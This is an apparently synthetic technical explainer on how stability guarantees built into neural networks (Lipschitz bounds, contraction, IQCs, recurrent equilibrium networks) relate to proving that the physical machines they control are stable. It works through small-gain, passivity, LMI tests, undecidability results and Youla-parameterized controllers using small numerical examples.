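# Built-in stability guarantees of neural networks and the safety of the physical systems they control

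## What a built-in guarantee says about a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. In most networks the parameters can take any values, and the resulting function can behave in almost any way. Some networks are built so that the function satisfies a fixed bound whatever values their parameters take, such as a limit on how strongly the output can react to a change in the input. This bound is a built-in guarantee. Control engineers value these guarantees because a network that steers a robot or a vehicle will eventually receive inputs unlike its training data, and a small change in input can make an ordinary network's output jump.

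The guarantee is a theorem about the network. It does not cover the motors, sensors, weight and delays of the machine the network controls, so showing that the machine is safe takes several further claims, each with its own assumptions.

### Plant, controller and model

The plant is the physical system under control. In cruise control, which holds a car at a set speed, the plant is everything between the throttle command that leaves the computer and the speed reading that comes back, including the engine, tyres, road and speed sensor. The controller turns each reading into the next command. Together they form a closed loop, in which the readings feed the controller and the commands feed the car. Errors can circulate in this loop because a bad command changes the speed, which then changes the next command.

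Engineers do their proofs on a description of the plant, the nominal model. A crude one for the car, with one step per second, is

next speed = 0.9 × speed + 0.1 × throttle

with speed in metres per second and throttle in percent (negative throttle stands for braking). Hold the throttle at 30 and the model car settles at 30 m/s, because 27 + 3 = 30. The speed is the model's state, meaning whatever a system carries over from one step to the next. A real car departs from the formula on hills, with a trailer, and in the moment before the engine responds. That departure is the model error.

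### Lipschitz bounds, gain, contraction and IQCs

Take a network without memory, whose output depends only on its present input. A Lipschitz bound for it is a number L such that

|φ(a) − φ(b)| ≤ L · |a − b|

for every pair of inputs a and b, where φ is the function that the network computes. If L is 2, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.2. The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant, in the definition that *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) gives; any larger number is still a valid bound, only a looser one. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, point out that computing the exact constant of an ordinary feedforward network is NP-hard, which in practice puts it out of reach for large networks. That is one reason to build the bound in beforehand.

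A network with a small L can still produce terrible outputs. For example, a controller that commands full throttle at every speed has L = 0, the lowest possible value, and accelerates the model car to 100 m/s.

In a system with memory, the effect of an input can linger, so the measure has to cover whole signals. The size of a signal is the square root of the sum of its squared values over time, and the gain of a system is the largest ratio of output size to input size. In the model car, one extra percent of throttle for a single second raises the following speeds by 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, a signal of size 0.23. Holding the extra percent for many minutes eventually raises the speed by 1 m/s, so the ratio approaches 1. No input gives a ratio above 1, so the gain is 1.

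Incremental gain is a stricter measure that applies the same ratio to the difference between two runs. The output of y = u · sin(u) is never larger in magnitude than its input, so the function's gain is 1. But around u = 31.4, changing u by 0.1 changes y by about 3.1, and this effect grows without limit farther out, so the incremental gain is infinite. In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that learned controllers need an incremental guarantee because they have to work over a wide range of conditions, including some absent from the training data, and not only near one known resting point.

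Contraction concerns the state. A system is contracting if any two of its trajectories x and z with the same input satisfy

|x(t) − z(t)| ≤ β · αᵗ · |x(0) − z(0)|

with a rate α below 1 and an overshoot β. Two model cars under the same throttle, one at 20 m/s and the other at 30, are 10 m/s apart, then 9, then 8.1, so α is 0.9 and β is 1. After 22 seconds less than 1 m/s of the gap remains. The overshoot leaves room for gaps that widen before they close. Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, use a two-number state in which the first number becomes half of itself plus twice the second, and the second drops to zero. Two copies that differ by 1 in the second number alone are 1 apart, then 2, then 1, then 0.5.

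Contraction is a much stronger property than staying within limits. Manchester and his co-authors explain that a standard recurrent network (one that feeds its state back to itself at each step) with squashing activation functions always stays in a bounded region, but its behaviour there can be chaotic, so that neighbouring trajectories diverge. Contraction rules this out, and it holds without reference to any particular resting point or trajectory. *R2DN* (2025), a paper on a later design of the same family, gives this second property as the reason for preferring contraction in models that must cope with unseen conditions.

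A Lipschitz bound and contraction are different properties. Contraction describes how a system's state evolves, so it does not apply to a memoryless network. In a system with state, a Lipschitz bound on each step does not by itself guarantee contraction. Consider a system that only adds up its inputs, next x = x + u. Each step has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in x, but two copies that start 10 apart stay 10 apart forever given the same inputs, and a constant input error of 0.1 adds up to 10 after a hundred steps. In the other direction, Revay and colleagues prove that every contracting model in their class has a finite incremental gain, though that gain can be large. For example, the system next x = 0.999x + u is contracting and has a gain of 1,000.

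An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) is a more general form of statement, which covers gain bounds as a special case. It is an inequality, quadratic in a component's input and output and summed over time, that the component's signals always satisfy. The incremental version compares two runs, with input difference Δu and output difference Δy, and requires for some quadratic expression σ that

σ(Δu, Δy), summed from time 0 to any time T, is at least −κ

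where κ is an allowance for different starting states and is zero if the states are equal. Choosing σ = γ²|Δu|² − |Δy|² gives back the bound γ on incremental gain. For the model car with γ = 1, the one-second throttle pulse contributes 1 to the sum and the squared speed differences take away 0.053 in total, so the sum never falls below 0.947. Other choices of σ express properties that have nothing to do with size. With σ = Δu · Δy the inequality says that output differences tend, over time, to have the same sign as input differences, a property known as incremental passivity, which roboticists use for machines that push against their surroundings.

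### For every parameter value

A network with a built-in guarantee has these properties whatever values training gives its parameters. An engineer could instead train an ordinary network and test for the properties afterwards, or add a penalty to the training objective, but neither method ensures that the trained network has them. As a simple example of a built-in guarantee, the system next x = a · x + u is contracting when a is strictly between −1 and 1. Instead of training a directly, an engineer can train a number θ and set a = θ / (1 + |θ|). With θ = 9, a is 0.9, and with θ = −1, a is −0.5. No value of θ makes a reach 1 or −1, so the system remains contracting throughout training. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (Shakib, 2025) describes a direct parameterization in these terms, as a mapping from freely chosen numbers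 to network weights under which any choice yields a network with the property.

The problem is harder with several states, because limits on individual weights no longer suffice. Manchester and colleagues give an example of two stable linear systems whose states eventually halve at every step. Averaging their weights produces a system whose state can grow by a quarter at every step, so a training run that moved in a straight line between the two stable models would pass through an unstable one.

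The recurrent equilibrium network (REN) of Revay and colleagues solves this for a large class of networks with memory. At each step, a REN computes its next state and output from weighted sums of its current state, its input and the outputs of a layer of simple nonlinear units, the neurons. The neurons may also feed one another, including in loops. Their values are then the solution of an equation, an equilibrium that the computer has to find at every step. Engineers call this an implicit layer. The network is contracting if a certain matrix built from the weights is positive definite, the matrix counterpart of being a positive number. Revay and colleagues build this condition into the weights, so they do not have to check it during training. They start from an unconstrained matrix X, form XᵀX plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, which is positive definite for any X just as x² +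 0.001 is positive for any x, and compute the weights from the result. The same construction ensures that the neuron equation has exactly one solution, and an extended version enforces a gain bound or another incremental IQC that the designer chooses. The neurons must have response curves with slopes between 0 and 1, as most common ones do. RENs include feedforward networks, many recurrent networks and all stable linear systems as special cases, so the class remains broad despite the restriction.

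Training therefore does not affect whether the network has the property. In one control example, Revay and colleagues chose the internal weights of a REN with 50 states and 500 neurons at random and fitted only its output weights. The network was contracting before any fitting. Shakib also proves that a trained REN keeps its contraction and IQC when it is reduced to any smaller number of states, though its accuracy is not guaranteed.

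The proof of the inequalities covers all inputs and does not use the training data, so the inequalities hold even on inputs that nobody foresaw. For the same reason, they cannot be used to certify that the network learned the right thing. Revay and colleagues trained RENs to predict how an F-16 fighter on the ground vibrates when driven by a shaker mounted on one wing. The figures below are for the variant whose neurons do not feed one another in loops.

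| Prescribed bound on incremental gain | Largest sensitivity found by search | Error on test data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| none (contraction only) | 91.0 | 16.2% |

The bounds held in every case, and the tight ones were close to the sensitivity the search found. The network with the strictest guarantee was the least accurate.

A network can also be called contracting when its trajectories converge very slowly. In the one-parameter example, θ = 999,999 gives a = 0.999999, and the gap between two trajectories takes about 693,000 steps to halve, or nearly two hours at a hundred steps per second. Designers can prescribe a rate for a REN, and anyone judging a guarantee needs the numerical values of α, β and the gain.

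### Where the network sits

The same theorem is about different things depending on the network's job, and there are five common ones.

Some networks are memoryless policies, which turn the current measurement directly into a command. Their guarantee is a Lipschitz bound, L, which means that an error in the measurement changes the command by at most L times the size of the error. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023) provides a building block for such policies, the sandwich layer, which has L = 1 for all parameter values. A stack of these layers also has L = 1, and scaling the result gives any other bound. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) tested Lipschitz-bounded policies on swinging up a pendulum and on the Atari game Pong. Policies with smaller bounds were more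 robust to disturbances, random noise and deliberate attacks than unconstrained ones. Spectral normalization, a widely used way of limiting L, greatly reduced performance under clean conditions, but the sandwich layer did not. These experiments tested sensitivity, and neither task required a proof that the control loop was stable.

A controller with memory is a recurrent network that takes in the stream of measurements and keeps its own state. Contraction here means that, for a given stream, the effect of the controller's initial state on its later states fades over time.

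In an observer, the network estimates the parts of the plant's state that no sensor measures. Built-in contraction makes all estimates converge to one another, whatever the initial guess. They converge to the true state only if the true trajectory is also a solution of the observer's equations, a condition that Revay and colleagues call correctness and that the network has to learn. For example, an observer that always outputs zero is contracting, but its estimates are wrong. If the observer's one-step prediction is off by at most ρ everywhere in the operating range, and there are no disturbances, they show that the estimation error eventually stays below 2ρ/(1 − α), times a factor that depends on how the proof measures distance. With ρ = 0.01, α = 0.9 and a factor of 1, that bound is 0.2, or twenty times the one-step error. They tested a REN observer on a simulated reaction-diffusion process,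 of the type that describes combustion, with one sensor in the middle. The estimate soon converged to the true state from a wrong initial guess, whereas a plain simulation from the same guess never did. However, the bound requires the one-step error to be small throughout the operating range, and training only makes it small at the sampled states.

The network can also be a Youla parameter, written Q, which works alongside a base controller that already stabilizes the nominal model. An observer predicts each measurement, and the differences between measurement and prediction are the innovations, which Barbara and colleagues call "surprises". Q turns these surprises into an extra command that is added to the base controller's. The guarantee on Q is that limited surprises produce limited extra commands and that two copies of Q fed the same surprises end up in agreement. Under suitable conditions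 on the model and the observer, any stable Q leaves the nominal loop stable.

Finally, the network may be the model of the plant, as in the F-16 example. Its guarantee then applies to the simulated responses, which will not grow without bound or turn chaotic on new inputs. It does not ensure that the real plant will respond the same way, and it can even prevent the model from matching the plant. For example, no contracting model can reproduce how an upright pendulum tips over from the slightest lean.

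### Four claims

Between a theorem about a network and a statement about a machine stand four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The network has the property.
2. The closed loop of the controller and the nominal model is stable.
3. The closed loop of the controller and the real plant is stable.
4. The machine stays in its safe set, the states it is allowed to be in.

The network's construction guarantees only claim 1. The cruise control shows how each of the other claims can fail separately. Suppose the car should hold 30 m/s, and the controller adds 15 percent of throttle for every metre per second below that speed and removes 15 percent for every metre per second above it. As a memoryless function, the controller has L = 15. On the nominal model, the speed error is multiplied each second by 0.9 − 0.1 × 15 = −0.6, so the error changes sign and shrinks, and the loop is stable.

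If we reverse the sign, so that the controller accelerates when the car is too fast, L is still 15 but the error grows by a factor of 2.4 every second, so claim 1 holds but claim 2 fails. A Lipschitz bound doesn't restrict the direction of the controller's response, so it can guarantee stability on its own only if it is small enough for the plant, as the small-gain condition requires.

A contracting controller does not guarantee a stable closed loop either. In one experiment, Barbara and colleagues added a REN to a stabilizing base controller and fed it the measurements directly. The plant was a textbook problem whose best controller can have almost no margin for error. Training often produced unstable loops, and some controllers that looked stable over the 100-second training runs diverged in longer ones. Contraction guarantees that two runs of the network converge if they receive the same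 input. In a closed loop, two runs with different states send different commands to the plant and get different measurements back, so their inputs differ.

If the sign is corrected but the real engine responds 30 percent more strongly than the model assumes, the factor becomes 0.9 − 0.13 × 15 = −1.05, and the car swings between too fast and too slow by a growing amount. Claim 2 was true and its proof had no error, but the proof was about the modeled car, whose engine responds less strongly than the real one.

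Claim 4 can fail even if the model is exact. Suppose the car starts at 26 m/s, with a target of 30 m/s and a limit of 32 m/s. One second later, its error has gone from −4 m/s to +2.4 m/s. The car is then over the limit at 32.4 m/s, even though the loop is stable by any definition.

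## From a network property to a stable loop

The cruise control became unstable when its sign was reversed, although its Lipschitz bound stayed the same. An unstable plant shows how little such a bound decides. Take a plant whose state grows by 20 percent at every step if nothing acts on it,

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

and three controllers of the form u = −kx, with k = 0.5, 0 and −0.5. All three satisfy a Lipschitz bound of 1. Each step multiplies the state by 1.2 − k, which is 0.7, 1.2 or 1.7. From a start of 1, the state after ten steps is about 0.03, 6 or 202. The same certificate is true of the loop that settles and of the two that diverge, so any conclusion about the loop needs a theorem that also uses facts about the plant.

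### The small-gain theorem

Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, looked for conditions on the separate components of a loop that would keep the loop's signals bounded. He used gain, among other quantities. By the small-gain theorem, a loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their gains is below one.

The proof follows a signal once around the loop. Let e be everything that enters the plant, namely an outside disturbance d plus the controller's command c. The plant turns e into an output y with |y| ≤ γ_P · |e|, where the bars stand for the size of a whole signal, and the controller turns y into a command with |c| ≤ γ_C · |y|. Therefore

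|e| ≤ |d| + |c| ≤ |d| + γ_C · γ_P · |e|

If γ_C · γ_P is below one, the last term can move to the left-hand side, which gives

|e| ≤ |d| / (1 − γ_C · γ_P) and |y| ≤ γ_P · |d| / (1 − γ_C · γ_P)

A limited disturbance thus causes a limited response. Moving the term is valid only if |e| is finite, which is part of what the proof has to show. Proofs usually handle this by measuring the signals only up to some time T, so that their sizes are finite, and then showing that the bound is the same for every T. Nonzero starting states add a constant to the bound.

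*Graphical Nonlinear System Analysis* (2021) gives the same formula for incremental gains, and *A homotopy theorem for incremental stability* (2024) adds that the loop's equations then have exactly one solution for each outside signal. The incremental version suits networks with built-in guarantees. A memoryless network's Lipschitz bound also bounds its incremental gain, and a REN can be built with a prescribed bound on its incremental gain. A linear plant's incremental gain equals its ordinary gain.

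A stable plant shows what the theorem delivers:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t)

A constant input of 1 brings the state to 2, and no input gives a larger ratio of state to input, so the gain is 2. The theorem then covers every controller with a gain below 0.5, including nonlinear controllers and those with memory. For linear controllers u = −kx, we can compare this with the exact condition. The loop is stable when 0.5 − k lies strictly between −1 and 1, which means k lies strictly between −0.5 and 1.5.

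The theorem is exact for negative k. At k = −0.5, the factor is 1 and disturbances accumulate forever. The formula for the response is also exact here. With k = −0.4 it gives 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10, which is the actual gain of the loop x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + d(t). But the theorem misses two thirds of the stable positive values of k, including k = 0.5, which brings the state to zero in a single step.

The small-gain theorem is conservative for a particular controller because it must hold for every controller with the same gain, including the worst. *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps* (2017) proves that, for plants built around a linear system, a single bound on the loop's gain can hold for every controller of gain up to α only if the plant's gain is below 1/α. So knowing only the controller's gain is not enough to relax the theorem's condition. But the worst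 controller may have memory, and a memoryless network with the same gain bound may not destabilize the loop.

The small-gain theorem cannot prove that a controller stabilizes an unstable plant, because such a plant has no finite gain. A single brief input can leave an output that grows without limit. No other theorem that uses only an upper bound on the controller's gain can prove it either, because every such bound also allows a controller that does nothing, which leaves the plant unstable.

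The usual remedy is to stabilize the plant first. In the unstable example, a base controller of −1.2x cancels the growth and leaves x(t+1) = v(t), where v is the network's addition to the command. The gain from v to x is 1, so any network with a Lipschitz bound below 1 can supply v. *Neural network controllers for uncertain linear systems* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2022) applies a related idea to networks that replace a traditional controller. Its stability conditions use the largest difference between the two control laws and the Lipschitz constant of that difference, both computed exactly by mixed-integer optimization. The network's own Lipschitz constant can then be large. In the scalar example, a network that differs from −1.2x by a function with Lipschitz bound 0.9 can have a constant as high as 2.1 and still stabilize the plant. The method covers linear plants whose uncertain coefficients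 are mixtures of known extreme cases.

### Testing plant and network together

A test that uses the direction of the controller's response as well as its size can handle unstable plants directly. Let the network compute φ and let the command be u = −φ(x). Suppose the slope of φ is always between 0.3 and 2.1, so that inputs Δx apart give outputs that differ by between 0.3 and 2.1 times Δx. In the form of a quadratic inequality, this is

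(Δφ − 0.3Δx)(2.1Δx − Δφ) ≥ 0

Two runs of the unstable plant that are Δx apart will be 1.2Δx − Δφ apart one step later. Multiplying out shows that

(1.2Δx − Δφ)² = 0.81Δx² − (Δφ − 0.3Δx)(2.1Δx − Δφ)

The product being subtracted is never negative, so at each step the squared distance falls to at most 81 percent of its previous value, and the distance to at most 90 percent. This holds for every network with slopes in that range. A designer can guarantee slopes in that range by setting φ(x) = 1.2x + 0.9ψ(x), where ψ is a network with a built-in Lipschitz bound of 1.

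With one state, we could have found the same range by trying constant values of k, but this shortcut fails with several states. Aizerman conjectured in 1949 that if a loop is stable for every constant gain in a range, it is also stable for every nonlinear function whose graph stays between those gains. Kalman conjectured a similar result in 1957 for functions whose slope stays in the range. A lecture on nonlinear control from LTH, the engineering faculty at Lund University, lists both conjectures as false, so we need a proof that covers the nonlinear loop itself.

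The general test has the same structure as the scalar one. A weighted sum of squares and products of the states, xᵀPx, replaces the squared distance, and the matrix P is unknown. Each neuron contributes a quadratic inequality for its response curve, multiplied by an unknown nonnegative weight. The solver searches for a P and a set of weights that together prove xᵀPx decreases. This requirement is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), and the search is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem that standard software solves. A function that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and decreasing along every trajectory is a Lyapunov function, and finding one proves stability.

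Disturbances fit into the same scheme. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, state the general condition, called dissipativity, for a disturbance d and a performance output e:

V(x(K)) − V(x(0)) ≤ s(d, e), summed over the steps before K

V is the storage function, which is analogous to stored energy, and s is the supply rate. As with IQCs, s = γ²|d|² − |e|² gives a gain bound and s = d · e gives passivity. Each component that the designer knows only roughly adds another inequality, in the form of an IQC.

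*Stability-certified reinforcement learning* (Jin and Lavaei, 2018) used this approach to find ranges for a policy's partial derivatives within which the loop has a finite gain. The certificate covers every policy within those ranges, so it does not need the network's weights. The plant must have a linear part that is already stable, plus a limited nonlinear or uncertain part. The method was tested in simulations of aircraft formations and of frequency control in a power grid. *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability* (2021) uses a Lyapunov function to compute the largest Lipschitz bound that the controller of a nonlinear plant may have when the plant's parameters vary within limits.

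Other tests apply to a single trained network with known weights. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, certify the stability of loops with linear plants, and a second theorem adds IQCs to cover delay, unmodeled dynamics and some nonlinearities. The method gives an ellipsoid of starting states from which the loop settles, which is a subset of the full region of attraction. They applied it to a nonlinear inverted pendulum and to the sideways motion of a vehicle with an uncertain actuator. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, train a controller by heuristic search and accept it only if it then passes a separate check. They also prove that, for one unstable plant with a single state and hard actuator limits, such a controller can achieve a lower long-run cost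 than any finite-order linear controller, which is a reason to accept the harder proof.

The network can also be part of the plant model. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (Shah and Cortés, 2025) uses linear matrix inequalities (LMIs) to compute a controller for models in which commands multiply states and trained networks supply the remaining terms. The controller guarantees local exponential stability within a stated region around the target. The paper demonstrates the method in simulation on a system with four states.

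All these tests replace each nonlinearity with a set of functions that satisfy the same inequalities. The loop must be stable for every function in the set, which can make the tests very conservative. Junnarkar and his co-authors compared an LMI test with α,β-CROWN on a simulated inverted pendulum controlled by a recurrent network with two internal states and eight neurons. α,β-CROWN is a program that divides the region into small boxes and computes a guaranteed bound on each, using the actual nonlinear functions. In one case a disturbance torque acted on the pendulum, and in the other the real torque could differ from the command by up to 25 percent. The areas are in radians times radians per second.

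| Test | Area certified with disturbance | Area certified with torque error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMI, initial controller | 0.16 | 0.80 | 2 seconds in each case |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and storage function | 8.2 | 6.0 | 9 and 21 minutes |
| α,β-CROWN, after training both | 12.5 | 8.1 | 32 and 115 minutes |

In the disturbance case, the certified area grew by a factor of 51 between the first two rows, although the loop was the same. A search for counterexamples also gave 8.2, so almost no more area could be gained with that storage function. A small certified region may therefore be due to a coarse test rather than a fragile loop. The sharper test took minutes or hours on a very small network and could require a prohibitive amount of computation on a large one.

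Another way to reduce the waste is to describe the neurons more precisely. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) and *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) derive inequalities specifically for this function and apply them to linear plants. Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, describes the ReLU exactly by requiring its input z and output y to satisfy y ≥ z, y ≥ 0 and y(y − z) = 0. He then searches for a polynomial Lyapunov function for plants with polynomial equations. His examples go up to 50 states and several hundred neurons.

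### Passivity

Passivity removes the limit on the controller's gain. A passive system cannot give back more energy than it has received plus what it had stored at the start. One example is a cart with mass m and a little friction, with a force F as its input and its velocity v as its output. The power going in is F · v, and the stored energy is ½mv². A controller F = −φ(v) whose force always opposes the motion removes energy at the rate v · φ(v), so it stops the cart whatever its mass, and φ can be as steep as the designer likes. By contrast, if the friction is 0.1 newtons per metre per second, the gain from force to velocity is 10, and the small-gain theorem covers only controllers with a gain bound below 0.1.

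The passivity theorem, as Griggs, Anderson and colleagues (2007) state it, guarantees that a feedback loop of two systems is stable if both systems are stable and passive and one of them is also input strictly passive with finite gain. A memoryless controller φ is input strictly passive if v · φ(v) is at least a fixed positive multiple of v² for every input v. Griggs and colleagues note that many loops meet neither this condition nor the small-gain condition.

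Passivity can be built into a network just as a Lipschitz bound can. If g is any network with a bounded output, the controller φ(v) = (0.1 + g(v)²) · v meets the condition for all parameter values, because a square is never negative. *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) describes the matrix version for models of whole machines. A port-Hamiltonian model represents a system by its stored energy, the energy exchanged between its parts, and its losses. Writing the loss matrix as R = LLᵀ ensures that damping never adds energy to the model, whatever L training produces. With diffusion noise, this can hold only on average, not in every run. The average property still holds when several such systems are connected.

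*Co-Learning Port-Hamiltonian Systems and Optimal Energy-Shaping Control* (2026) trains a controller on a learned model of this kind. The controller reshapes the total energy so that its minimum lies at the target. The paper claims that the true system is also locally asymptotically stable, meaning that its state returns to the target from nearby. The claim requires the true system to be port-Hamiltonian and the reshaped energy to have a strict local minimum at the target, but it does not require the learned parameters to be exact.

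Delay is the most common reason that structure fails. Suppose the controller on a 1 kg cart receives the velocity 50 milliseconds late. If the cart has reversed in the meantime, the force pushes in the direction of motion and adds energy. With F = −kv and negligible friction, the loop is stable only if k times the delay, divided by the mass, is below π/2, so k must stay below about 31. Without the delay, any positive k works. On a 0.5 kg cart, the limit drops to about 16. A motor that takes time to build up its force has a similar effect. In both cases, the path from command to velocity is no longer passive, so the theorem does not apply, even if a particular loop happens to be stable. The sensor must also measure velocity at the point where the force acts, since a flexible part between the two can destroy passivity.

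*A rolled-off passivity theorem* (2021) combines the passivity and small-gain conditions to recover part of the lost guarantee. It proves a finite incremental gain for some loops where neither condition is sufficient alone, and it includes the passivity and small-gain theorems as limiting cases. A claim that relies on passivity for a real machine therefore needs evidence about the actuator and the delay, even when it needs little evidence about masses and friction.

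### No complete test

Engineers can certify more loops as tests improve, but no algorithm can settle every case. Korda proves that the global asymptotic stability of a linear plant controlled by a ReLU network is undecidable. No program, however long it runs, can correctly determine for every such plant and network whether small deviations stay small and every trajectory converges to the target.

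His proof is short. An earlier result established undecidability for systems of the form x(t+1) = sat(Dx(t)), where D is a matrix and sat clips each number to the range from −1 to 1. Two ReLU neurons reproduce the clipping exactly:

sat(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1

For x = 3 this gives 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, and for x = −5 it gives 0 − 0 − 1 = −1. A plant that takes the network's output as its next state behaves like the clipped system. A program that could decide stability for all ReLU loops could therefore also decide it for all clipped systems, which is impossible.

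*The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (Löfberg, 2026) extends the result to model predictive control (MPC), which chooses each command by optimizing over a short forecast. The problem remains undecidable for a one-step forecast, and also for three states and six inputs. It is still undecidable when the states lie in a bounded box that the loop never leaves. It is not known whether the problem is also undecidable for a plant with few states and a single input. Even where an algorithm exists, it may be too slow. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) points out that deciding asymptotic stability is NP-hard in general with a single neuron in the loop.

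As Löfberg explains, a general method has to allow an inconclusive answer, rely on conditions that are sufficient but not necessary, or run forever on some inputs. The semidefinite programs above rely on sufficient conditions. A certificate proves that the modeled loop is stable, but if the solver finds none, the loop may still be stable, and a larger search may or may not find the proof. Korda's theorem also rules out a formula for calculating from the plant and the weights how large the search has to be.

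When the LMI test fails, it is sometimes possible to prove that the loop is not stable. *Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation* (Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues, 2024) examines the dual problem, a companion optimization that has a solution when the LMI fails. If that solution satisfies a certain rank condition, the loop is not stable. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

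Engineers can still prove that a particular controller works. Checking a proposed Lyapunov function on a bounded region is much easier than deciding stability without a candidate function. Designers can also choose the controller's structure so that the proof is available before training starts, as with the slope range between 0.3 and 2.1 above.

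## Error in the plant model inside a stable-by-design controller

Designers can also build a stability guarantee into the controller by training only a Youla parameter Q, a network that acts on the innovations, which are the differences between the measurements and a model's predictions of them. If the model is exact, any stable Q keeps the loop stable, however high its gain. With an inexact model, Q can destabilize the loop, so designers usually keep its gain below a limit that shrinks as the model error grows.

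### One step of the controller

Take the stable plant from the small-gain example, written here with its measured output y:

y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + u(t)

The controller runs a copy of this equation, whose output is ŷ. At every step, the computer

1. subtracts ŷ from the measurement y, which leaves the innovation e
2. passes e through Q to get the command u
3. sends u to the plant and to the copy, which then predicts the next measurement.

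Suppose both outputs are zero and a gust pushes y to 1. The innovation is then 1. If Q multiplies its input by −0.5, the command is −0.5, which takes the plant to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the copy to −0.5. The next innovation is 0.5, followed by 0.25 and 0.125. A different Q would have moved the plant somewhere else, but it would have moved the copy by the same amount, so the innovations would have been the same. If w is the disturbance, subtracting the copy's equation from the plant's gives

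e(t+1) = 0.5e(t) + w(t)

The command has cancelled, so Q's output does not affect its input. Disturbances produce innovations, innovations produce commands, and commands move the plant. Each link in this chain is stable, so the whole chain is stable.

If a controller multiplied the measurement by a number q, the loop's pole (its factor per step) would be 0.5 + q. The loop would be stable only for q between −1.5 and 0.5, the range from the small-gain example with its sign reversed. If q multiplies the innovation instead, the loop is stable for every q.

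Process engineers have long used this scheme, which they call internal model control. Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses*, prove that for stable nonlinear plants with a finite incremental gain, every stable Q gives a stable loop, and every stabilizing controller can be written in this form for some stable Q. So if the model is exact, a designer can search only over stable Qs without excluding any stabilizing controller.

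A stable loop can still perform badly. A constant disturbance of 1 would move the uncontrolled plant to 2. With q = 100, it moves the plant to 402. With q = −0.5, the plant returns to zero, even if it responds 30 percent more strongly than the model. It does so because the prediction ŷ settles at 2u, which equals −e, so the output ŷ + e is zero. Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Youla-REN*, obtained a similar effect by training. They simulated a cart-pole, a cart that moves back and forth to balance a pole. Under a constant push, the trained controller kept the state near its target, whereas two linear controllers could resist the push only with a lasting error.

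### Adding a base controller and an observer

A plain copy doesn't work for an unstable plant. If the plant is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) and the copy starts 0.1 away from the true state, the difference grows by 20 percent at every step, whatever the command. The copy has to be corrected with the measurement, for example by

x̂(t+1) = 1.2x̂(t) + u(t) + 0.7(y(t) − x̂(t))

With y = x, the difference now halves at every step. This corrected copy is an observer. The plant also needs a base controller to stabilize it, and Q's output is added to that controller's command. If the whole state is measured, the plant can instead be copied with its base controller attached, as Wang and Manchester do. The copied system is then stable and needs no correction.

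This is the Youla construction, named after one of the engineers who developed it for linear systems in the 1970s. For nonlinear plants with unmeasured states, Barbara and colleagues make four assumptions:

1. With the base controller alone, the loop is contracting, and its response to disturbances and extra commands has a finite incremental gain.
2. The observer is contracting and also has a finite incremental gain.
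3. The observer is correct. If it starts in the plant's true state and there are no disturbances, it reproduces the plant's motion exactly.
4. The functions that describe the components are sufficiently smooth.

The third assumption is that the observer uses the plant's exact equations. The observer may still start from a wrong estimate of the plant's state, and the plant may be subject to unknown forces and measurement noise.

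Galimberti and colleagues also give a version with a base controller, which they present as an extension to plants that may be unstable. The theorem still requires the plant to have a finite incremental gain, which excludes the plant with the factor 1.2.

The guarantee does not depend on what the network is trained to do. Barbara and colleagues tested this in simulation with a cost that penalized only control effort, and heavily penalized commands above a soft limit. The policy that minimizes this cost is to do nothing, which leaves this plant unstable. Their network, a REN used as Q, greatly reduced the cost, and the loop remained stable. In a similar test by Wang and Manchester, the cost was the square of the command. The trained loop was again stable, but its state could drift slowly to a resting point away from the target. The cost did not include the target, so training did nothing to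 prevent this.

### Model error creates a second loop

Now let the real plant respond 30 percent more strongly to commands than the model:

y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + 1.3u(t)

The copy still uses the old equation. Subtracting it from the plant's, and leaving out disturbances, gives

e(t+1) = 0.5e(t) + 0.3u(t)

The command no longer cancels out of the innovations, as it did with the exact model, so Q's output now affects its own input. This creates a feedback loop between Q and the model error Δ, the system that turns commands into innovations. A constant command of 1 brings the innovation to 0.3 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, and no command gives a larger ratio of innovation to command, so γ_Δ is 0.6.

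The small-gain theorem applies to this new loop. Galimberti and colleagues prove that it is stable if

γ_Q < 1/γ_Δ

which in the example means that γ_Q must be below 1.67. Their proof is for stable plants without a base controller, and it uses ordinary gain. Wang and Manchester give the corresponding condition on incremental gains for uncertain linear plants with a base controller, and it makes the whole loop contracting. In their setting, Δ is the difference between the real and the modeled response with the base controller running, so changing the base controller also changes γ_Δ.

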